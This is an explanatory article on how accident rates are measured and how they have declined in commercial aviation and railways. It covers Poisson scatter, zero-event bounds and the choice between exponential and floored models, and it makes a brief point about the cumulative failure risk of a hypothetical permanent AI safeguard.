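# The long decline of accident rates in aviation, railways, mining, nuclear power and dams, and what it implies for a permanent AI safeguard

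## How accident rates are measured and how a decline can be described

An accident rate is the number of accidents in a given period divided by the amount of activity in which they could have happened. Over decades, and in some industries over more than a century, these rates have fallen steeply in several hazardous technologies, including commercial aviation, railways, coal mining, nuclear power and large dams. Paid work in general has also become much less deadly. Regulators and engineers use accident rates to track safety, and the long records also provide evidence about how low the failure rate of a complicated technology can go and how long it takes to get there. Because serious accidents are rare, and a record with few events is easy to misread, interpreting these records requires some statistics.

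### Rates, exposure and hazard

The number of accidents depends on both how dangerous an activity is and how much of it goes on. Dividing the number by a measure of exposure (flights, train-kilometres, workers, years of reactor operation) separates the two. Evans (2020), in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*, counted 25 fatal collisions, derailments and buffer overruns between 1967 and 1971, and 3 between 1997 and 2001. Trains covered 2.25 billion kilometres in the earlier period and 2.47 billion in the later one, so the rate fell from 11.1 to 1.2 accidents per billion train-kilometres, a slightly larger proportional fall than in the count alone.

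The right exposure measure depends on whose risk is in question. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Safety Overview 2021* (2022) divides accidents and deaths by train-kilometres to describe the overall risk of running a railway, and passenger deaths by passenger-kilometres to describe the risk to a passenger.

A hazard rate is a narrower measure, the probability per unit of time or use that a system still working will fail. Suppose an authority builds 1,000 small dams in one year and never rebuilds a dam that breaks. In the first year 100 break, and in the second year 90. (Real dams fail far less often; these numbers keep the arithmetic easy.) If we measure exposure by the number of dams standing at the start of each year, the first year has 1,000 dam-years of exposure and a hazard rate of 100/1,000, or 10% per dam-year. Fewer dams break in the second year, but only 900 were standing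 when it began, so the hazard rate is 90/900, which is still 10%.

Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, makes this exact by shrinking the year to an instant. The hazard rate is the probability of failing in the next short interval, given no failure so far, divided by the length of the interval as that length goes to zero. If F(t) is the probability of having failed by time t and f(t) is its rate of increase, then, as IEEE's *Hazard Function* puts it in symbols,

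h(t) = f(t) / [1 − F(t)].

Adding up h over a period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of surviving the period is e^(−H). A hazard of 0.001 a year adds up to 0.1 over a century, which leaves a survival probability of about 90%.

NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter in the US standards institute's engineering handbook, reserves the term "hazard rate" for things that fail once and leave the population. For a system that people repair and return to service, such as a railway, it uses "rate of occurrence of failures". The two numbers can be equal, so the distinction usually makes little difference. It matters when a system cannot be restored after it fails, because then only the first failure is relevant.

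### Why small counts jump about

Take an industry that has three fatal accidents a year on average. If the accidents happen independently, and each flight or journey carries only a tiny risk, the yearly number follows the Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k accidents when the expected number is λ is

P(k) = λ^k e^(−λ) / k!

When λ = 3, about 5% of years have no accidents, 2.2% have exactly seven, and 3.4% have seven or more. Over 20 years in which the danger never changes, there is a 64% chance of at least one year without accidents and a 49% chance of at least one year with seven or more. In that period, neither kind of year would be the result of a change in safety standards.

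These are realistic numbers. According to PACTS, the British Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety, the expected number of fatal train collisions and derailments in the European Union, Norway and Switzerland together was 3.89 in 2019. At that rate, chance alone would produce seven or more in about one year out of ten.

Clusters of accidents mislead in the same way. In July 2014, three passenger planes crashed within eight days. *Another tragic cluster but how surprised should we be* (2014), an article in the statistics magazine Significance, counts 91 crashes of commercial flights carrying at least 18 passengers in the previous ten years, or an average of 0.2 crashes every eight days. At that rate, the chance of three or more crashes in one particular eight-day window is about 1 in 1,000, but the chance of such a cluster at some point in ten years is about 6 in 10. The second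 figure is the relevant one because nobody had picked the window in advance. The article describes this as a simple model that ignores differences in risk between parts of the world.

Death counts vary more than accident counts because a single accident can kill many people. Evans's British list for 1967 to 2019 has 81 accidents and 321 deaths. One person died in each of 37 accidents, while the 1967 derailment at Hither Green killed 49, or 15% of the total. Evans therefore estimates the accident rate first and multiplies it by the average number of deaths per accident (3.96), which shows no significant trend. For 2019 this gives 0.17 accidents and 0.69 deaths a year. The trend in accidents is usually more reliable than the trend in deaths, although it would miss a change in the severity of accidents.

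This limits what anyone can conclude about a single country or company. Schäbe and Braband (2020), in *Application of the Cox Regression Model for analysis of Railway Safety Performance*, fitted a declining curve to fatal train accidents in several European countries from 1980 to 2019 and tested whether chance could explain the decline. The decline was statistically significant for Germany, France and the United Kingdom. Italy's chart also slopes downward, but the decline was not significant. Estonia had only two accidents in forty years, too few for a test to show much. They also compared neighbouring five-year periods. Greece went from two accidents to one, but the 90% interval for the underlying change runs from a rise of about 27% a year to a fall of about 40% a year.

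More traffic or more years of observation make an estimated accident rate more precise only if they bring more accidents. NIST notes that precision improves with the square root of the number of failures, so a test in which 5 of 10 units fail is more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 fail. An industry's accident rate therefore becomes harder to estimate precisely as the industry becomes safer. Schäbe and Braband recommend counting lesser incidents, which are more common. This makes the statistics more precise, but it assumes that the rates of incidents and disasters rise and fall together.

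### When nothing has happened

Sometimes the count is zero. A zero does not show that the risk is zero, but it does put a ceiling on it, and the ceiling is simple to derive. Let p be the chance of an accident in one trial (a flight, say, or an operation). The chance of n trials in a row without an accident is (1 − p)^n. Now look for the value of p at which so clean a record would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

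n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With any larger p, the chance of seeing no events would be below 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n trials produce no events, the rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. This matches the Poisson result above, in which an expected count of three leaves a 5% chance of seeing none.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 operations without a death. Under this rule, showing from a clean record alone that a machine's yearly chance of failure is below 1 in 1,000 requires observing 3,000 machine-years without a failure.

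The upper bound can be much higher than the best estimate. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson consider a hospital where 100 patients have undergone a new procedure without harm. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the risk. They propose a point estimate of 2/(5n), or 0.4% in this case. The bound is 7.5 times the estimate, and the hospital's data are compatible with both.

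Evans found no fatal collision, derailment or overrun on Britain's railways from 2008 to the end of 2019. If the rate was constant, twelve years without an accident give an upper bound of 3/12, or 0.25 a year. His estimate for 2019, which uses the whole record back to 1967, is 0.17 a year, below that bound. His fitted rates add up to about three expected accidents over the twelve years, so the chance of having none was roughly one in twenty. That might mean the true rate had dropped below his fitted rates. The evidence is weak, though, because the period starts right after the last accident, and choosing a period for its lack of accidents makes that lack look more surprising than it is.

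### Three shapes of decline

Suppose now that a rate really is falling. The simplest description is a fall by the same percentage every year, which is an exponential decline toward zero:

r(t) = r₀ e^(−βt)

Here r₀ is the starting rate and β is the speed of the fall. Evans fits this curve, as do Schäbe and Braband. It is convenient because its halving time, the time the rate takes to fall by half, is constant and equal to ln 2/β, or about 0.69/β. For a decline quoted as a percentage per year, dividing 70 by the percentage gives the approximate halving time in years. A fall of 7% a year multiplies the rate by 0.93 each year and halves it in 9.6 years. At 2% a year halving takes 34 years, and at 10% it takes under seven.

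Evans estimates a fall of 7.4% a year for Britain, a halving time of 9.4 years. His standard error is 0.9 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from about 7.5 to 12.5 years, a range too wide for the decimal place to mean much. For Europe since 1990, PACTS reports a fall of 5.6% a year, a halving time of a little over 12 years, with a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 17.

The rate might instead fall exponentially toward a floor, a positive level c below which it never goes:

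r(t) = c + (r₀ − c) e^(−βt)

Accident rates would have a floor if some accidents had a cause that no improvement could affect. NIST describes a similar pattern in manufactured products, whose failure rates drop quickly in the first weeks or months of use and then stay level for most of the product's life. But that pattern describes one batch of products as it ages, while an industry redesigns its equipment and rules over decades, so it is at most a reason to take the possibility of a floor seriously.

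The last shape is a power law:

r(t) = r₀ (1 + t/s)^(−a)

The constants s and a set how fast the curve starts and how steeply it falls. A power law falls toward zero with no floor, but the percentage improvement shrinks every year, so each halving takes longer than the one before. Reliability engineers have used power laws for repairable equipment for decades, drawing partly on US Army work from the 1970s. NIST calls the model very successful. Many learning curves, which relate accidents to accumulated experience, are also power laws.

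In theory, the three curves lead to very different future rates. The table gives an invented example in which all three rates start at 100 and reach 12.5 after thirty years. The exponential halves every ten years, the curve with a floor falls toward 2, and the power law has s = 44 and a = 4.

| Year | Exponential toward zero | Exponential toward a floor of 2 | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
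| 10 | 50 | 49 | 44 |
| 20 | 25 | 24 | 22 |
| 30 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 40 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 2.1 | 0.87 |
| 200 | 0.0001 | 2.0 | 0.11 |

The columns differ little over the first forty years. In an industry of constant size that starts with ten accidents a year, the exponential would have produced about 135 accidents in total by year 40, the curve with a floor about 133 and the power law about 126. Chance alone moves such totals up or down by about 12, so no analyst could identify the true curve from that record. But by year 100 the rate with the floor is about 20 times the plain exponential rate, and by year 200 about 20,000 times.

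A plot on a logarithmic scale makes the curves slightly easier to tell apart. The exponential becomes a straight line, the curve with a floor bends until it is flat, and the power law keeps bending without ever going flat. In the example, the power law's yearly improvement falls from 9% at the start to under 3% by year 100, and the time needed to halve the rate rises from 8 years to 27. However, the bends show up late, when accidents are few and the Poisson scatter is largest relative to the count. For the same reason, a plateau, meaning a stretch of years without a clear decline, need not be a floor. It may be a run of bad luck on a falling curve or a pause before the next improvement.

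The shape of the decline matters for a permanent AI safeguard, a hypothetical AI system meant to protect humanity from catastrophe indefinitely. Railway operators can investigate an accident and resume service, but such a safeguard might get no second attempt, so the relevant quantity is its hazard rate summed over all the years it must operate. If that rate falls exponentially toward zero, the sum stays finite, but if the rate has a floor, however low, the sum grows without limit and the safeguard eventually fails. The accident records of older technologies are among the few sources of evidence about which shape to expect.

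## Commercial aviation: passenger risk halving about every ten years

From 1968 to 1977, one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a commercial flight worldwide. From 2018 to 2022, one died for every 13.7 million. The second figure comes from *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), in which MIT professor Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra extended a series from Barnett's earlier papers. The MIT News release *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives the full series, and the last two columns below are calculated from it.

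| Period | Passenger boardings per death | Improvement on the period before | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | – | – |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 2.1 times | 7.3% |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times | 5.4% |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times | 7.0% |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times | 10.2% |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times | 7.1% |

The improvement of 1.7 times in the last row is equivalent to 2.1 times in ten years, so it does not show a slowdown. The last period is only five years long, and its midpoint comes 7.5 years after the midpoint of the previous decade.

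Barnett and Torra estimate that the risk has fallen by about 7% a year over the long run, which halves it about every ten years. Gallagher's *Steady Improvement* (2024), a reprint of a Flight Safety Foundation article, quotes their finding that "the annual percentage rate of decline did not fall". The decline is therefore exponential, with no sign so far of a floor. If the risk of 1 in 7.9 million had kept falling by exactly 7% a year, it would have averaged about 1 in 13.6 million in 2018–2022, almost exactly what Barnett and Torra found.

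That agreement is partly luck. The published rates imply only about 1,000 passenger deaths in those five years, among about 14 billion boardings. One more crash with 240 deaths would have raised the risk to about 1 in 11 million and reduced the improvement per decade from a factor of 2.1 to 1.6. The study divides the world's countries into three groups. In the two safer groups, 153 passengers died, 123 of them in a single China Eastern crash in 2022.

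### What the number measures

Death risk per boarding is the number of passengers killed divided by the number of passengers carried. A trip with one change of planes counts as two boardings. Barnett took his accident data mostly from the Flight Safety Foundation and his passenger numbers mostly from the World Bank. He includes deaths from deliberate attacks, such as bombings and shoot-downs, as well as from accidents.

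Simpler measures of safety can mislead. Analysts often count hull losses, meaning aircraft destroyed or damaged beyond economic repair. Barnett (2006) compared two crashes from 2005 that each count as one hull loss. An Air France Airbus crashed in Toronto and all 291 passengers survived, while a Helios Airways Boeing crashed near Athens and all 115 passengers died. Distance flown is also a poor measure of exposure, since most accidents happen near takeoff or landing.

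Barnett used to prefer another measure, the chance of dying on a flight picked at random, which gives a crash that kills everyone on a small, half-empty plane the same weight as one that kills everyone on a full jumbo jet. Barnett (2015) found that the worldwide risk per flight improved by only 14% between 2000–2007 and 2008–2015, because it rose in the least developed countries while falling by more than half elsewhere. His later series, which measures risk per boarding, shows a nearly threefold improvement at about the same time. The periods differ somewhat, and the later series includes 2017, when Barnett (2020), in *Aviation Safety*, counted only eight passenger deaths in air accidents among more than four billion travellers. Still, the steady halving describes risk per boarding, and risk per flight has declined less regularly.

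### Deaths from Covid-19

The series excludes deaths from Covid-19 transmitted on aircraft. Barnett and Torra estimate these separately, at about 4,760 worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022. They estimate about 1,200 such deaths in the United States between June 2020 and February 2021, before vaccines were widely available. Most of the Americans who died would have caught the virus from someone who had been on the plane, without having boarded it themselves. One Irish flight led to 46 further infections on the ground.

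The study acknowledges that these estimates are imprecise, but the deaths they describe, caused by a hazard from outside the industry, outnumber those from crashes and attacks by more than four to one. Including them would bring the 2018–2022 risk to about 1 in 2.4 million, slightly worse than in 1998–2007. Leaving them out makes sense when judging whether airlines are getting better at preventing crashes, as they had for fifty years, but less sense when counting how many people die because of air travel.

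The death risk from accidents and attacks fell during the pandemic, from 1 in 11.1 million between January 2018 and February 2020 to 1 in 17 million between March 2020 and December 2022. It fell even though airlines lost many experienced workers and then hired quickly when traffic returned, which could have made crashes more likely. A steady decline of 7% a year would have given roughly 1 in 12 million and 1 in 15 million, so the first period was a little worse than the trend and the second a little better.

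### What made flying safer

Barnett mentions collision-avoidance equipment, training and the work of the US regulator and accident investigators, but he doesn't measure how much each contributed. According to an earlier MIT News release, *Study: Commercial air travel is safer than ever*, he doesn't explain the causes and would welcome research that does. Separating the causes is hard because airlines adopted many improvements in the same decades, often across whole fleets at once. The accident records do offer some indirect evidence about each cause.

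The first improvement came from jet engines, which have fewer moving parts than the large piston engines they replaced and let aircraft fly above much of the weather. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) describes dramatic improvements in the fatal accident rate during the first decade of jet travel. Airlines have lost 1.76 aircraft per million departures of the original Boeing 737 from the 1960s, 0.88 of the second generation from the 1980s and 0.16 of the third from the late 1990s. (The fourth, the 737 MAX, had two fatal crashes soon after its introduction.) Some of this elevenfold improvement must come from better design. But the oldest 737s also did much of their flying when airports, weather forecasts and training were worse, so these figures can't show how much of the improvement is due to design.

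A comparison of jets with turboprops, which use turbine engines to drive propellers, has the same problem. Turboprops had 3.70 accidents per million flights in 2021–2025 and jets had 0.98, according to the airline trade association IATA (2026). Among IATA's member airlines, however, the rates were 1.16 and 0.78. So most of the gap seems to come from who flies turboprops and where, rather than from the aircraft themselves.

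Ground-proximity warning systems are designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which the crew unknowingly flies a working aircraft into the ground. The first systems used a radio altimeter to measure height above the ground and sounded an alarm if that height shrank too quickly. US regulators required them on large airliners from the mid-1970s, after a TWA jet flew into a mountain near Washington in December 1974. Because the altimeter measures straight down, the warning could come too late when an aircraft was approaching a steep slope. In the 1990s manufacturers added a map of the world's terrain, which the computer compares with the aircraft's position and path.

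Boeing lists only one fatal accident of this type among the 31 that Western-built jets had from 2016 to 2025. That fits the claim that the warnings work, although better navigation and approach procedures should also have reduced these accidents. Such accidents still happen elsewhere in aviation. In 2025 a turboprop from the Commonwealth of Independent States flew into the ground, killing 48 people, more than a tenth of that year's deaths.

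In a collision avoidance system, each aircraft carries a transponder that answers radio signals from the other, and a computer estimates how soon the two will meet. If that time gets too short, the system directs one crew to climb and the other to descend. The United States has required it on airliners with more than 30 seats since the end of 1993. The commands carry a small risk of their own. Boeing's list for 2025 includes two flights on which someone was seriously injured when the aircraft responded to one. The system stops giving these commands close to the ground, where an order to descend could be fatal. The collision near Washington in January 2025 happened at about 300 feet, well below the height at which the commands stop.

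Training changed after investigators found that crews sometimes crashed working aircraft because they failed to share information. In 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the crew worked on a landing-gear problem. NASA held a workshop on crew communication in 1979, and in 1981 United began teaching what is now called crew resource management. The training teaches junior officers to speak up when something looks wrong and captains to listen to them. Its effect is even harder to isolate than that of a warning device, because it doesn't target a single category of accident.

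The industry found many of these problems by investigating accidents. An international agreement makes the state where an accident happens responsible for investigating it and publishing a report, so that an airline in one country can learn from a crash in another. But the industry learns from its failures less consistently than its reputation suggests. IATA found that states had completed only 63% of the reports due on accidents from 2019 to 2023 in line with their obligations, and only 19% of those due on accidents in Africa.

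### Confidential reports and the trouble with counting incidents

Crashes are too rare to reveal every danger, so aviation also collects reports of things that almost went wrong. The best-known programme is the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States, which began in 1976. Pilots and controllers send reports to NASA, which removes names before passing on the information. The regulator generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations they report promptly. Without that protection, the people who know most about a mistake would have good reason not to report it.

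Incident reports help to find hazards, but it is much less clear that their number indicates the risk of death. Barnett (1997) noted that accidents plus incidents per 100,000 US domestic flights doubled between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s. Over the same years, the passenger death risk per flight fell by a factor of three.

He then compared incidents and death risk across major US airlines from January 1990 to March 1996. If incidents were a good proxy for danger, airlines with more of them should have had a higher death risk. The correlation was slightly negative, at −0.10. It was −0.29 for accidents alone and −0.34 for serious accidents alone, so removing the minor events made the measure worse. With only about ten major airlines, correlations this weak could easily be chance, but they don't support the idea that incidents track deaths.

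This is a problem for Schäbe and Braband's suggestion that railways count lesser incidents. The larger count may measure something else, such as how willing people are to report, because a confidential reporting system records more incidents when it works better.

### The crashes of 2024 and 2025

On 29 December 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737 crashed at Muan in South Korea, killing 175 passengers. On 29 January 2025, an American Eagle jet collided with an army helicopter near Washington, killing all 64 people on the jet and three in the helicopter. Fortune (2025) cited an aviation expert who saw a troubling recent trend. On 12 June, an Air India Boeing 787 lost power after taking off from Ahmedabad and crashed, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the investigation was still open when the official accident figures for 2025 appeared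 in July 2026.

Those figures are the latest for a full year. They differ a lot depending on who compiled them.

| Compiled by | Flights covered | Accidents in 2025 (2024) | Fatal accidents in 2025 (2024) | Deaths in 2025 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Scheduled commercial flights, aircraft over 5.7 tonnes | 85 (95) | 4 (10) | 387 (296), including people on the ground |
| IATA | Commercial passenger and cargo flights, including charters, aircraft of at least 5.7 tonnes | 51 (54) | 8 (7) | 394 (244), on board only |
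| Boeing | Western-built jets over 27 tonnes | 36 | 3 | 67, on board only |

ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, reports that fatal accidents fell by more than half, while in IATA's wider dataset they rose by one. Boeing's death total is so low because it leaves out the Ahmedabad crash, whose cause category is still "unknown". Boeing excludes all such accidents and will add the crash when its official classification changes.

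Accident figures for a given year can change after they are published. IATA (2025) first reported 40.6 million flights for 2024, with 12 accidents in North America and a rate of 1.20 per million flights there. A year later, after revising its definition of an accident and its flight data, IATA reported 37.9 million flights, 14 North American accidents and a rate of 1.49.

A first test of whether these crashes broke the trend is to compare the number of fatal accidents with the number that chance would produce. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) gives an average of 7 fatal accidents a year for 2016–2025. If accidents follow a Poisson distribution with that average, 40% of years would have 8 or more. There were 15 in 2024 and 2025 together, against an expected 14, and chance alone would produce 15 or more in 43% of two-year periods. The average includes 2024 and 2025, but excluding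 them changes it very little.

The same caution applies to improvements, such as the drop from 10 fatal accidents to 4 in ICAO's figures. If the underlying rate had been the same in both years, a total of 14 accidents would still split at least that unevenly about 18% of the time.

But most fatal accidents are small, and people worried about these three because they were large and close together. All three happened within 166 days, and each killed more than 60 people. IATA's ten-year average of 208 deaths on board per year is consistent with perhaps one or two crashes of that size annually. That rate is uncertain, so the table gives the chance of such a cluster for three different average rates.

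| Large crashes per year on average | Chance of three or more in one particular 166-day period | Chance of such a cluster at some point in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 43% |
| 1.5 | 3% | 77% |
| 2 | 6% | 94% |

As with the three crashes of July 2014, the right-hand column is the better guide, and by that measure the cluster is not unusual. The accidents also had little in common. One happened on landing, one was a mid-air collision and one followed a loss of power after takeoff.

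IATA's fatality risk is another check, because it doesn't depend on the size of the aircraft. Each accident counts as the share of people on board who were killed, so a crash that kills half of them counts as 0.5, and the total is divided by the number of flights. The risk was 0.06 per million flights in 2024 and 0.17 in 2025, against a ten-year average of 0.12. Together, the two years had the equivalent of about nine crashes with no survivors, the same as two average years. The death toll of 2025 was nearly double the average mainly because the aircraft that crashed at Ahmedabad was large.

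So the crashes are compatible with normal random variation, but that doesn't show that nothing got worse. Fifteen fatal accidents in two years are compatible with any underlying rate from about 4 to 12 a year, so the danger could have risen by half and this test would probably not have detected it.

From 2023 to 2025, the risk was about 1 death per 18 million passengers, assuming passenger numbers grew in line with flights. This matches the trend in Barnett's series, continued at a decline of 7% a year. The match depends on including 2023, an exceptionally safe year with 72 deaths according to ICAO (2025). ICAO's rates for 2024 and 2025 were 65 and 78 deaths per billion passengers, which together come to about 1 in 14 million, while the trend predicts about 1 in 19 million for those two years. ICAO's deaths include crew and people on the ground, so the risk to passengers alone was somewhat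 lower.

The longer records show different rates of decline. In Boeing's figures, the fatal accident rate fell by 60% between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025, or nearly 9% a year. IATA's figures show one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, a fall of about 5% a year, which would halve the rate in 13 years. The five-year average of IATA's fatality risk fell from 0.21 in 2016 to 0.12 in 2019, but was still 0.12 in 2025.

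The plateau in that last stretch may be just noise, since each five-year average contains the equivalent of only about 20 crashes without survivors. If the true risk had kept falling by 7% a year, two successive five-year averages would still look this flat roughly one time in ten.

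## Railways: automatic train protection and the fall in fatal collisions

Fatal train accidents have become rarer at nearly the same pace as airline deaths. Evans estimates the decline at 7.4% a year in Britain and 5.6% a year (95% interval 4.2% to 7.1%) in Europe as a whole. In his European analysis, which PACTS summarises, he estimates a rate of 0.85 fatal collisions and derailments per billion train-kilometres in 2019.

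Evans has re-estimated the European trend several times as new data came in. Evans (2011), in *Fatal Train accidents on Europe's railways*, found a fall of 6.3% a year up to 2009, with an interval from 3.9% to 8.7%. Evans (2022), in *Rail Safety*, found a fall of 5.4% a year up to 2017. The later estimate lies well inside the earlier interval, so the difference doesn't show that the decline slowed.

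Railways are a useful case because the effect of one device, automatic train protection, is easier to isolate than the effect of training or better engines in aviation. The device is aimed at a well-defined type of accident, and after a collision investigators can usually tell whether it would have helped.

### How a train passes a stop signal

Railways divide a line into sections and normally let only one train into each at a time. Trains are often detected with a track circuit, which runs a weak current through the rails of a section. A train's axles connect the two rails and short the circuit, which turns the signal at the section's entrance red. The signal before it shows yellow, which means the driver of a following train should start braking.

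Trains need that early warning because steel wheels grip steel rails poorly. From speed v, with constant deceleration a, the distance needed to stop is

d = v² / (2a)

With hard braking of 1 metre per second squared, a train needs about 390 metres to stop from 100 km/h and 1,540 metres from 200 km/h. A driver who first reacts at the red signal is therefore usually too late. He may have missed the yellow, read the signal for a neighbouring track, or expected the red to clear because it usually does. Most such mistakes are harmless, since British main-line signals typically have about 180 metres of spare track beyond them. A collision happens when the train continues into a junction that another train is crossing.

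For decades British trains had only a warning system. A horn sounded in the cab before a yellow or red signal, and the train braked if the driver didn't press a button. But the horn was the same for both colours, drivers pressed the button many times a day, and once they had pressed it the system did nothing more.

The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) brakes the train whatever the driver has acknowledged. At a red signal, transmitters between the rails trigger the emergency brake of any train that passes. With 180 metres to spare and the same hard braking, only a train doing less than about 68 km/h would stop in time, so TPWS also has a speed trap some way before the signal. Passing one transmitter starts a timer on the train, and if the train reaches the next transmitter too soon, the brakes come on. Because TPWS checks the speed at only one point, a train can pass the trap slowly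 and then accelerate. The standard layout also can't stop the fastest trains within the spare distance.

Continuous supervision closes these gaps. A computer on the train knows the distance d to the next place where it must stop, and keeps calculating the highest speed from which it still can:

v = √(2ad)

With the same braking, a train can stop within one kilometre from 161 km/h and within 100 metres from 51 km/h. Real systems assume weaker braking and add a margin. If the train goes faster than this curve allows, the computer applies the brakes. The German-designed LZB system sends data to the train through a cable laid between the rails, while the newer European standard uses beacons or radio. Either way, the railway has to equip whole lines and every train that uses them, which costs far more than fitting transmitters at selected signals.

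### Why Britain chose the cheaper system

On 12 December 1988 a commuter train ran into the back of another near Clapham Junction in London, and 35 people died. A technician had left an old wire in place while rewiring a signal, which then failed to turn red behind a stationary train. Train protection equipment would have received the same false all-clear, and Evans lists Clapham as an accident that the equipment could not have prevented. The public inquiry still recommended full train protection. While the inquiry was sitting, two trains passed red signals within three days of each other, one at Purley and one at Bellgrove, and the collisions killed seven people.

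British Rail tried continuous supervision on two routes. In 1994 it calculated that equipping the network would cost about £14 million per death prevented, several times what the railway normally spent to save a life, and the government agreed that this was too much. Opponents of full protection argued that the same money could save more lives elsewhere. Supporters replied that the public minds one disaster with thirty deaths more than thirty separate deaths, and that an average over a few decades may miss the worst disasters.

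Two collisions on the main line into Paddington then seemed to prove the supporters of automatic train protection right. In September 1997 an express passed a red signal at Southall and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The express carried protection equipment from the trial, but it was switched off, and the older warning system was not working either. In October 1999 a commuter train without protection passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and collided with an express at a combined speed of 209 km/h, killing 31 people.

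Evans's list shows how much these accidents changed the calculation. From 1967 to 1994, accidents that full protection would have prevented killed 85 people, or 3.0 a year. Including the years to 1999 adds 39 deaths and raises the average to 3.8. If the benefits rise in proportion, the cost per death prevented falls from £14 million to about £11 million. The supporters were right that the average had been too low, but even with the higher average, full protection would not have been good value by the railway's own standard.

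By then the government had settled on TPWS. Regulations made in August 1999, two months before Ladbroke Grove, required train protection across the network by the start of 2004 and allowed TPWS, the cheaper system, in most places. Evans estimates that TPWS reduced the expected number of deaths in 2003 from 4.1 to 2.5, a cut of 39%. The railway's risk model, which builds its estimate from about 130 kinds of accident, has consistently given higher estimates of the remaining risk. Its estimate for 2016 was 2.3 expected deaths, compared with Evans's 0.9.

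### How much of the decline protection explains

The table, calculated from Evans's data, gives fatal accidents per billion train-kilometres in Britain, separating the junction collisions that TPWS mainly targets from accidents that no form of train protection would have prevented.

| Period | Junction collisions after passing a red signal | Accidents protection could not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1967–1976 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
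| 1977–1986 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 1987–1996 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 1997–2001 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2002–2019 | 0 | 0.2 |

The rate of junction collisions in Britain did not fall for 35 years, but then there were none between 2002 and 2019. At the old rate, there would have been about ten in that period, and the chance of having none would have been around 1 in 18,000. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) is among the clearest cases of a technical fix working, though it was probably not the only reason for the change, since the railway also moved badly placed signals and trained drivers differently after Ladbroke Grove.

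But the accidents that train protection could not prevent had already fallen by more than 90%, and they had been far more common to begin with. Junction collisions account for only about a tenth of the total fall in the accident rate since 1967–1976, though their share of the deaths is larger because of Ladbroke Grove. Train protection could also have prevented speeding derailments and rear-end collisions after a train passed a red signal, but the last fatal ones on Evans's list happened in 1980 and 1984, long before TPWS.

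The share may be larger for Europe as a whole. Signals passed at danger caused 40% of fatal accidents in 1990–1999 and 21% in 2010–2019, according to *European rail accident rate declined by 80% since 1990* (2021), the European Transport Safety Council's summary of an article by Evans. Evans credits the spread of train protection. If the total accident rate of the 1990s is set at 100, twenty years of decline at 5.6% a year bring it down to about 33. Accidents caused by passing signals fall from 40 to 7, and all others from 60 to 26.

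On these numbers, the fall in accidents at signals accounts for half of the total decline. That is an upper limit for the effect of train protection, because other accidents also fell, by 57%, without it. If accidents at signals had fallen only that fast, they would have ended at 17 rather than 7. The extra 10 points are about 15% of the total decline. Train protection therefore probably accounts for between 15% and 50% of the decline, though even this range is uncertain. Evans's analysis from the previous year, as summarized by PACTS, found no long-run change in the mix of causes, perhaps because it grouped the causes more broadly.

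### Positive Train Control and the Shinkansen

The United States made the opposite decision from Britain, although the economics were similar. In September 2008 a commuter train at Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal while its driver was texting, and the collision with a freight train killed 25 people. Within weeks Congress required Positive Train Control on main lines that carry passengers or the most dangerous chemicals. A computer on the locomotive combines satellite positioning with data received by radio, and brakes the train if it is about to pass a stop point, exceed a speed limit, enter a work zone without permission or run through a switch set the wrong way. The federal regulator estimated that the costs would be about twenty times the safety benefits, but the law required it to impose the system anyway.

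The original deadline for installing Positive Train Control was the end of 2015, but the railroads didn't finish until the end of 2020. Before then, trains derailed after taking curves much too fast in Philadelphia in 2015, killing eight people, and near DuPont, Washington, in 2017, killing three. Positive Train Control is designed to prevent this kind of derailment.

Japan's high-speed network, the Shinkansen, has had continuous speed supervision since it opened in 1964, and no passenger has died in a collision or derailment on it. By the rule of three, 62 years without such an accident put an upper limit of about one in 21 years on the underlying rate. The record can't be credited to train protection alone, because the Shinkansen also has its own fenced tracks without level crossings or freight trains, and its trains brake automatically when sensors detect an earthquake. In 2005, a derailment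 killed 107 people at Amagasaki, on an ordinary Japanese line where the equipment did not check speed before a sharp curve.

### What train protection leaves untouched

Evans attributes about 3% of railway deaths to collisions and derailments, or 1% if suicides are included. In 2023, 841 people died in railway accidents in the EU, according to Eurostat figures in EU Reporter's *Rail transport fatalities continued to rise in 2023*. Of those killed, 58% were on the tracks without permission and 27% were using level crossings. Eurostat counts suicides separately and recorded 2,357 in 2024.

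These deaths have fallen more slowly. The total for 2023 was about a third lower than in 2010, a fall of roughly 3% a year before adjusting for traffic. It was even lower in 2021, and Eurostat attributes the rise since then largely to traffic returning after the pandemic. PACTS reports that the rate of severe accidents at Europe's level crossings fell slowly between 1990 and 2019, and that the fall was barely statistically significant.

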